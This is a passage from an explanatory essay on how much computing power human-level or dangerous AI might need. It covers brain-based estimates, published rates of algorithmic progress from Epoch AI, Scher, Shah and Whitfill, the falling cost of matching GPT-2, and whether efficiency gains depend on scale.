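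Cannell's case has a bigger gap, though, when it comes to the minimum compute. He calculates how much energy each of the brain's operations uses, but not how many operations a task requires. A person might take ten seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers. In that time the brain uses 200 joules, enough for an H100 to do nearly 300 trillion multiplications or additions. Cannell accepts that the brain is inefficient at arithmetic, and limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. Science and programming are too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to them.

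The brain may also have to use methods that suit its slowness. Software that has to find the sine of an angle in two steps must look up the answer in a huge stored table. With 200 steps, it can calculate the sine without a table. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, so a brain that has to recognise a face in a fraction of a second must do it in few steps, with many parts working at once. A chip that takes a billion steps a second could use long calculations with much less memory, although nobody knows whether such methods exist for most of what people do.

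Cannell's case that the brain's methods are efficient too depends partly on the success of neural networks, which resemble the brain in some ways. Networks trained on photographs, for instance, develop edge detectors much like those in the first visual area of the cortex. He calls this part of his argument "softer and less quantitative", and says his record of predictions supports it. The resemblance is some evidence that both use a good method for vision, but it doesn't rule out a better method than the brain's for mathematics.

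### Smaller brains and half brains

There is more direct evidence that less than a whole brain can be enough. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of a child's two cerebral hemispheres to stop severe epilepsy. Most of these children can walk and talk afterwards, and a few have finished university. Many have lasting intellectual disabilities, though the illness that led to the operation may have caused some of these.

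For some people, then, one hemisphere is enough for advanced study. But the operation removes far less than half of the brain's neurons, because it leaves the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which contains about four-fifths of them. Even if half a brain were always enough, that would only halve the ceiling, while Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000.

Differences between healthy people are about as large. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed about 2 kilograms, while that of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, weighed about 1, though France died at 80 and brains shrink with age. Brain size accounts for only a few percent of the variation in intelligence test scores. Some people also achieve far more than others on the same 20 watts. John von Neumann's brain probably used no more power than anyone else's, so a brain can do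 more than the typical person achieves. But nobody has found ability like his in a brain a tenth of the normal size, so this doesn't show that ordinary human ability could fit into a much smaller brain.

Bird brains are smaller still, and birds can do less than people. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, or 1 percent of a human brain, and has about 2 billion neurons. Ravens can still plan ahead and save a tool they will need later, and their relatives in New Caledonia make tools. The long-finned pilot whale has roughly twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person does, but it has no technology, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to ability across species. Ravens show that planning and tool use are possible with a small brain, but they don't do science, so they aren't evidence that human-level work is possible with one.

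Paul Christiano suggested in 2018 that an intelligence no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, might far outcompete people at those tasks. He compared this with chess, where a program that beats any human can be much smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked the comparison and found it plausible, because a chess network with under 50 million parameters can play at a superhuman level, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Christiano said that science makes better use of the brain than chess does.

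### Finding the method

Yudkowsky has made a much stronger claim. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human researchers got one to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

A 286 carried out perhaps 2 million instructions a second, hundreds of millions of times fewer than Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. Video at 320 by 200 pixels and 30 frames a second contains about 1.9 million pixels per second, so the chip could spend about one instruction on each and would have none left for reasoning. A program could process only part of the picture, as eyes do. But a 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed for human-level work. He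 knows of no written justification for Yudkowsky's figures, and evidence from the brain doesn't justify them either.

Byrnes's own prediction is less extreme, but he thinks it could come true much sooner. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a new kind of AI that learns more like the brain does will. He expects one gaming card to be enough both to train such a system from scratch and to run it at a human level. Training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If he has GPT-4 in mind, which OpenAI trained that year, this is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or three years on an RTX 5090 at peak speed.

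That is hard to reconcile with his ceiling of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain. Thirty-two years at that speed comes to 10^23 FLOP, which would take the card about 15 years. His prediction for training therefore holds only if the true figure is well below the ceiling, as he believes it is, or if a machine can learn from much less experience than a person does.

The cortex is his main evidence that such a method exists. It has about 100 million similar units, each with about six layers, and he thinks they all run roughly the same learning method. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Yet that design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which they needed on the African savannah.

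One reply is that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it by now, given the rewards. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in very profitable technologies. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier, and the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize. The last example also weakens his case, because it shows that a problem can stay unsolved for more than a century. He himself says that decades of work and billions of dollars have not revealed how the cortex works, and that dozens of theories about it contradict one another.

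A simple idea can also take a long time to become useful. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander lists the main discoveries behind today's language models, starting with neural networks in the 1950s. Networks with several layers came in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design that nearly all language models now use) in 2017, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. He argues from this list that needing a new paradigm doesn't make human-level AI distant, because the wait depends on how large a change we need. It could be a few years for an idea on the scale of the transformer, or many decades for one on the scale of neural networks themselves. AI systems that do research might shorten either wait.

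The upper bound holds even if Byrnes is wrong about language models and nobody ever understands the cortex. If Carlsmith's central judgement is right, some program would let a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s do the intellectual work of one skilled person, though one such person may not be dangerous alone. The brain doesn't provide that program or a way to estimate when someone will write it.

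## How fast has the compute for a fixed capability fallen?

Researchers measure how quickly the methods in use have improved by comparing AI systems from different years that perform equally well and working out how much less compute the later ones took to train. "Equally well" usually means that the systems get the same score on a set of tests or predict text with the same accuracy. These studies don't track how much compute an AI needs to help with weapons, do AI research, work at a human level or take over.

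### The compute-equivalent gain

When a new method matches an old one's performance with less training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs.

Suppose an old training method takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP to reach 60 percent on some test, and a new one takes 2 × 10^22, a fourfold gain. A developer who still uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP can now build a model that would have taken 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP with the old method. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute. This figure is correct only if the gain is also fourfold at the larger budget, and some methods help large training runs more than small ones.

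The yearly rate of improvement is the total gain raised to the power of one over the number of years. If a new method needs a quarter of the compute of one from two years earlier, the rate is 4^(1/2), or 2× a year, and the compute needed halves every 12 months. At 3× a year it halves in under 8 months, and at 10× in under 4. After five years, a given performance needs 1/243 of the original compute at 3× a year and 1/100,000 at 10×.

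Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026, prefers the term "software progress" to the more common "algorithmic progress" because the progress includes better data as well as better algorithms.

### Two ways to estimate the trend

The simpler way, which Ho calls "lines on a graph", starts by choosing a level of performance and finding the first model that reached it. The researcher then looks for later models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that level. The researcher repeats this at other levels and averages the results.

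The other way is to assume an equation that relates performance, compute and time, and fit it to the data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Here, any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain counts as progress in software.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the equation

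C = k ln F + b.

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the software. The values of C come from combining 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

They then calculated the rate in three steps:

1. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Any difference in capability within such a family should come from compute. The average over three families was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score.
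2. With k known, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. They asked how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. The answer is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

So the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year.

### The estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, published one of the first estimates in 2020. They found that the least compute needed to train an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later found that the compute needed for image classifiers halved every 9 months, or fell 2.5× a year, with a plausible range of 1.4× to 8×.

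For language models, most people cite *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and others. They fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. When Ho recalculated the interval with updated data, it widened to between 1.5× and 64×.

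Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, estimated a much faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, he fitted a line for each capability level to show how fast the training compute needed to reach it fell. He took capability scores from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and training compute from Epoch AI. The median rate was 16× a year, but an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more was about 60×.

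Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after someone has first reached it. In his example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests, which implies that the training compute needed fell by about 40× a year. But the newer model writes out much longer chains of reasoning and costs more to use.

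| Estimate | Data | Method | Fall in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Least compute to match AlexNet | 1.7× (44× in total) |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical | About 3× (95% interval 1.8× to 6.3×, later 1.5× to 64×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language models, mostly from 2023 on | Statistical | 6× (1× to 50× across model families) |
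| Scher at MIRI (2025) | Language models, 2023–2025 | Lines on a graph | 16× to 60×; his overall judgement is 20× (80% interval 2× to 200×) |
| Ho at Epoch AI (2026) | Earlier estimates | Personal judgement | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |

Ho's rough estimate of 10× a year covers all training, including the later stages that earlier studies mostly left out. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his number might vary from day to day. He is more confident that the true rate is at least several times a year, because different methods are all consistent with that and individual cases support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this comparison implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

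The range of published estimates has changed little since. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no new estimate of the rate after February 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, still uses the 2024 figure for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, also from a 2024 study, while Barnett gives 3× to 60×.

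The compute needed to run a model of a given ability has fallen too, though the evidence comes from prices. The price of using such a model has dropped 9× to 900× a year, depending on the test and the level of ability. Much of that drop comes from cheaper chips, competition, and developers spending more on training to get a smaller model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites Hans Gundlach and others, who tried to isolate the effect of better software. For open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they estimated a drop of 3.2× a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5× to 6.8×.

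### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the problem is that few models have both a known training compute and comparable test scores. One of Scher's lines, through six models, implies that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year, while another, through two models, implies 2-fold. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. This was because xAI had used more compute on Grok 4 than the best methods of the time required, not because AI software improved fivefold in a month. Treating the difference as a monthly trend would give a fall of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

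Statistical methods also depend on a few models. Ho and colleagues had only three families of four models each to estimate k from. The Llama 3.1 family gives a rate of 20× a year and the Llama 2 family gives 4×, and they don't know why the two differ so much. When they estimated k from all their models at once, the rate fell to 2.7×. They think this rate is too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the method attributes some of the effect of better software to compute. When they estimated the effects of compute and time together, using much the same data, they got 20×.

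Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make newer models look better than they are. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which major companies had published scores with ten on which they hadn't. Models did slightly better on the published ones, by 0.12 on the capability scale, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies can tune for a type of question as well as for a particular test.

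The training compute counted for a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a larger model, usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis, while Scher kept them in because later developers can in practice learn from earlier models. Scher's choice suits estimates of how soon other people could match an existing system, but an estimate of the compute needed to reach a capability from scratch would have to include the larger model's training. Ho and colleagues' result changed little when they included distilled models, to about 5×, but companies often don't disclose which models they distilled.

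Most estimates also leave out post-training. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then train it further on good answers, people's preferences and problems with checkable solutions. They rarely publish how much compute this second stage takes. If newer models use more compute in this stage, leaving it out underestimates their total training compute and makes the estimated decline too steep. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as the first stage for the vast majority of the models in his data, though not for Grok 4.

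### Shah's exchange with Scher

When Scher's result came out, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that it depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He thought the developers of both models had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match theirs with much less. He wanted separate rates for catching up with such models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

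Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell from about 60× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about how much the results depended on the two models. He thought the drop in the average was still large for two data points, so he preferred the median.

Shah still thought Scher's method overstated progress. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, or to have seen the questions during training. They are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to running the model. Scher replied that running costs are usually small compared with what a malicious user could afford. That may be true of a single cyberattack, but is less convincing for a system that would have to work for months. Shah and Scher agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress.

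Scher and Shah ended their argument by making forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute needed to train a model that scores 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 times less. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, or 13 times less, with an 80 percent range from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Their forecasts were much closer to each other than their argument had suggested. The year is now over, but checking who was right would require a reliable compute figure for whichever small model reached 65 with the least training, and an index that still uses the same tests.

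### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the 2024 study has a deeper problem. The study's equation assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so that all developers, from universities to Anthropic, have equally good methods in any given year.

Whitfill shows what can go wrong with a simplified equation that looks only at the amount of training text:

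ln L = constant − β ln D − g t − β ε.

L is the model's error when it predicts new text, D is the amount of training text, and t is the year. β measures how much the error falls with more text, and g measures how much it falls each year. The last term, ε, is how far a developer's methods are ahead of everyone else's that year. The rate of progress, g/β, is how much extra text would reduce the error as much as one year of better methods does.

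Nobody observes ε, so the 2024 study leaves it out. This does no harm if ε has nothing to do with the amount of text that developers use, but there are reasons to expect a connection:

- Developers with the best methods may also have the largest datasets. More text then looks more useful than it is, β comes out too high, and the study underestimates progress.
- Developers with the best methods may be able to win with less text. Models with little text then do surprisingly well, β comes out too low, and the study overestimates progress.

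Whitfill can't say for certain which effect is stronger, but he has some evidence. In experiments that vary the amount of text and keep the methods fixed, β is about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. If bias explains the whole gap, the study overstated the rate about ninefold. That rate is the logarithm of the yearly factor, so 2.7× a year would become about 1.12×.

Whitfill stresses that this is a first pass and that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the sizes of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year could look like 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on whether better methods coincided with more text or less. He also cautions against taking those exact figures seriously. Ho, whose paper Whitfill is criticizing, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating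 rebuttal".

Whitfill's remedy is to run experiments in which researchers choose the method and the amount of compute themselves. Until there are more of these, a useful check is to measure how much compute it now takes to match one old model.

### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, who was one of OpenAI's founders, has been trying to match it as cheaply as possible with a project called nanochat. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours, at $8 an hour each:

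32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000.

In January 2026, he got a slightly higher score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after training for 3.04 hours on eight H100s. That cost about $73. The price had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

Some of that is cheaper hardware. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the rest might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's factor | Basis |
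|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's figure of 30 percent more FLOP per dollar each year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Guess |
| Optimisation, which keeps chips busier | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better training data | 8 | Guess |
| Total | 600 | Karpathy's costs |

The hardware factor is well supported. Google's processor had a peak speed of about 420 trillion FLOP/s, and at peak speed the chip time used in the 2019 run was enough for 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Karpathy's run used enough chip time for about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 93 times less. Dividing the 600-fold fall in cost by 93 gives a fall of a little over 6-fold in the price of chip time.

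The other three factors therefore have to multiply to about 93, and Byrnes's guesses for them multiply to 100. He offers these guesses as one plausible split and says he has never trained a language model. If one of them is too high, another must be too low, because their product is fixed.

For learning algorithms, he starts from experiments by Gundlach and others. Using only part of the network for each token saves a factor of two or three, and five smaller design changes together save less than a factor of 1.5. He adds a factor of two for improvements that the experiments didn't cover. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the 600 doesn't include the saving from inventing the transformer.

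Optimisation reduces the time a run takes without reducing the number of operations. Gundlach estimated its effect in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), using an earlier copy of GPT-2 that Karpathy trained for $672 in 2024. He attributed a factor of 10 to hardware and 3 to using fewer FLOP, which left about 2.25 for optimisation. But his hardware factor uses the higher of the H100's two published speeds, which doesn't apply to an ordinary network like GPT-2. With the lower speed, hardware accounts for about 5.5 and optimisation for about 4. Gundlach also warns that some of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. For example, OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and estimates range from about 10 to 100.

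Data is the largest of Byrnes's guesses. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. Since CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, Byrnes would be shocked if that made no difference. Gundlach thinks better text saves only 2× to 4× if the amount of text stays the same. He attributes more of the gain to how developers use the text, such as choosing the right amount and not repeating it many times. There is some direct evidence that the choice of text matters. In March 2026, contributors to nanochat switched to a different collection and the training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, which brings the cost of matching GPT-2 below $50 at Karpathy's price per hour.

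Gundlach also studied a contest in which people train a much smaller network, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed accuracy on fixed data. He estimates that since 2019, better methods have cut the FLOP needed about 30-fold, or 1.6× a year. That is far more than Byrnes's factor of 5 for algorithms. But the contestants tune everything for one small model, and the contest's founder says some of their tricks probably won't work on larger ones.

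Comparing GPT-2 with the trend estimates means leaving out hardware, which doesn't change the number of FLOP, and optimisation, which only keeps the chips busier. On Byrnes's figures, algorithms and data then account for a 5 × 8 = 40-fold saving over seven years, or 1.7× a year. Even if the whole 93-fold saving came from algorithms and data, the rate would be only 1.9× a year. Both rates are well above the 1.12× that Whitfill's correction would imply, but below every estimate for language models in the earlier table. GPT-2 is very small by today's standards, so this comparison would miss any gains that appear only in large training runs.

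An RTX 5090 gaming card would need about 15 months to supply as much chip time as OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Karpathy's January 2026 recipe would take about five days on the same card, if the card ran as efficiently as his H100s.

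## Do efficiency gains depend on having a lot of compute?

The compute needed to match GPT-2 falls every year, but more slowly than estimates for larger language models would suggest. One possible reason is that some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Suppose a new method makes a 10^25-FLOP run as good as an old-style run a thousand times larger, but makes a 10^18-FLOP run only as good as one 20 percent larger. The best models would improve enormously, but a model trained on a gaming card would barely improve. A steep trend among the largest models would then be weak evidence about what a small training run can produce.

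### Changing one part at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* implies.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Each one put an older version of one part back into a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error in predicting web text.

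| Modern part | Older part | Compute saved by the modern part |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
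| Newer schedule for shrinking the adjustments | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

These savings don't multiply. Putting back four of the older parts at once (all except gradient descent) raised the compute needed 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold expected if the savings multiplied. The increase was 2.7-fold when Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs instead of curves fitted to many runs. They suggest that parts work best alongside others from the same period.

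They then went back to LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can draw directly on every earlier token. At small scale, all the tested changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. For changes they didn't test, published estimates give further factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

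This comparison was tiny in scale. A transformer reaches the error in question after about 10^15 FLOP, which an RTX 5090 could perform in five seconds at peak speed.

### How one change can produce a growing gain

To see what happens with more compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

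error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the error that even the best possible model would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A larger α means the error falls faster as compute grows. The fitted values are A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the modern transformer.

Setting the two errors equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. If the transformer used C FLOP, the gain is roughly

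gain = 9.4 × 10^-6 × C^0.388.

| Transformer's training compute | Its error | Compute an LSTM needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 5.4 | 6 × 10^15 FLOP | 6× |
| 10^17 FLOP | 4.2 | 4 × 10^18 FLOP | 37× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 3.1 | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 540× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.7 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600× |

Every row uses the same transformer design, so going from the first row to the last requires no new invention. The efficiency gain grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

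The last row is the compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, though GPT-4's was about 1,600 times larger. They calculate a gain of 3,360× at their 2023 budget. The table's figure is slightly higher because the published coefficients are rounded. They divide the gain into three factors: 352 for replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7 for a better balance between model size and the amount of text, and 2.6 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88 percent of the total.

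The balance between model size and training text also matters more in larger runs. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at similar rates. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the later advice cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and about 46 at 10^25 FLOP.

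This means that measured efficiency can rise without any improvement in methods. If all research on methods had stopped once the transformer existed, and companies had simply trained larger transformers each year, the compute needed to reach any fixed error would not have fallen. Yet in Gundlach and colleagues' example of this, efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year when the models are compared with LSTMs, and not at all when each is compared with an ordinary transformer of the same date.

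A scale-dependent gain can still let a small computer reach an ability that would otherwise take far more compute. On these curves, an LSTM would need more than twice GPT-4's training compute to reach an error of 2.7, whereas a transformer could get there in about two years on one RTX 5090 at peak speed. Someone who knew only LSTMs would have overestimated the minimum compute by a factor of thousands. But the gain comes once, when people adopt the new design, and there is no reason to expect a similar one every year.

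### How far the curves can be trusted

The 3,360-fold figure depends on extending the curves a long way. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho noted that the LSTM runs in an earlier version of the study used less than 10^17 FLOP. Extrapolating from there to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP spans about five orders of magnitude, and over that range a slightly wrong slope can make the estimate very wrong. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the two slopes 25 percent smaller or larger while leaving the measured error at 10^16 FLOP unchanged. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, and most of it still came from the transformer and the better balance.

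The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years working out how best to enlarge transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little similar work on LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with compute, which would shrink the gap. The estimate has already changed. The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 put the total at 6,930×.

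On the other hand, they may have missed some scale-dependent gains. They treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20, so the estimates differ considerably.

Other changes do seem to help by about the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found similar slopes for transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also reports almost identical slopes for different optimisers in larger runs.

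It is also unclear how much of the 2024 study's trend comes from scale-dependence. One reader of Byrnes's post on the subject pointed out that the study includes many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute. In principle, it can therefore compare an early transformer with a later one of the same size, and would find no progress if the later one were no better. But the reader also noted that compute and date rise together so closely in the data that their effects are hard to separate.

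Ho thinks better data is the other main explanation for the fast trend. He points out that models improved in the year before his review even though training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by methods whose gains depend on scale.

### Progress in small training runs

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest behind Gundlach's estimate of 1.6× a year since 2019, measures small-scale progress more directly. Since 2024, contestants have raced to train a network of about 124 million active parameters on eight H100s until its error on FineWeb text falls to 3.28.

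Almost all of the time saved within the contest came from doing fewer operations. Using the chips more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

The gains are similar in a second track with a network of 350 million parameters, and look similar but slightly smaller with a network of 1.5 billion parameters. According to Gundlach, none of the winning changes is clearly scale-dependent. However, the contest could easily miss a scale-dependent method, because nobody can enter a much larger network to demonstrate the method's advantage.

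The speedrun results also differ somewhat from those of the laboratory experiments. They imply a gain of 6.77× for 2019 to 2023, while an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results implies 2.85×. Gundlach suspects that contestants have tuned their methods too closely to one task, but he also thinks his experiments probably missed some innovations.

At 1.6× a year, the compute needed for a fixed result falls about tenfold in five years, compared with 243-fold at 3× a year. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research, because the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. Forethought concludes that if much of that fall depends on ever-larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer than its designers expect, and there would be less need to restrict research. That reasoning works for gradual improvement,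 but another change as large as the transformer could still undermine the cap.

The speedrun can't measure the effect of better data, because its training text is fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, or about 13 hours on an RTX 5090 at peak speed.

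At that scale, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate savings would give a factor of 44, so the gains overlapped here too.

The recipes alone improved by 1.24× a year, well below the speedrun's 1.6×. Some of the difference may arise because a published recipe has to work for models of many sizes, whereas speedrun contestants can adjust everything for a single size.

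Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models. A small network can't store much, so poor text wastes its capacity, while a large one may be able to learn from almost anything. If so, better data helps small developers more than large ones. They also think the main value of newer recipes may have been to stop very large training runs from failing, a benefit that would hardly show up in runs of 10^19 FLOP.

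### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes thinks people confuse several kinds of progress when they quote a single yearly rate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he sorts improvements into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | New network designs and optimisers | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and its correct settings |
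| Long context | Ways to process long texts without running out of memory | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Optimisation | Faster code, less precise numbers, better use of many chips | Can be large, but has a ceiling |
| Data | Text written by experts or by larger models, better filtering | Important, but he has no figure |
| Changes that aren't efficiency gains | Training on people's preferences, long chains of reasoning, images, tools | Doesn't fit on this scale |

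Optimisation has a ceiling because a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time, and a number can't take up less than one bit. Much of this work also only offsets problems that large clusters create. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60 percent of their peak speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then do difficult and valuable work to bring it back to 60, but someone with a single gaming card wouldn't need that work.

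A reader who criticised Byrnes's first version supplied figures that are consistent with this. A 2019 training program reached 30 percent of peak speed on one chip, while Meta reached 38 to 43 percent on 16,000 chips when it trained Llama 3.1.

The same reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than forty innovations. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many of the others, including an optimiser called Muon, which the reader credits with an efficiency gain of about 2× by itself. Gundlach replied that the study deliberately leaves these out because it covers only methods from 2012 to 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to 10×.

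Recent design changes can bring only modest efficiency gains. One design in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) was about 1.34 times as efficient as an ordinary transformer near 10^20 FLOP.

Another reader argued that Byrnes's last category does contain efficiency gains, because a developer saves training compute if a small model trained to reason matches a larger one that wasn't. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning helped as much as using about ten times the training compute, although it also makes a model need more compute to run. Byrnes answered that he was explaining two particular claims about yearly progress and didn't mean to dismiss the other changes. The reader's broader definition is more useful for estimating the minimum compute, because someone who wants a dangerous ability can use the saving whichever category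 it belongs to.

Reasoning may also depend on scale. Developers often train it by having a model attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought thinks the method probably works poorly below a certain scale, but says no conclusive experiment has shown this.

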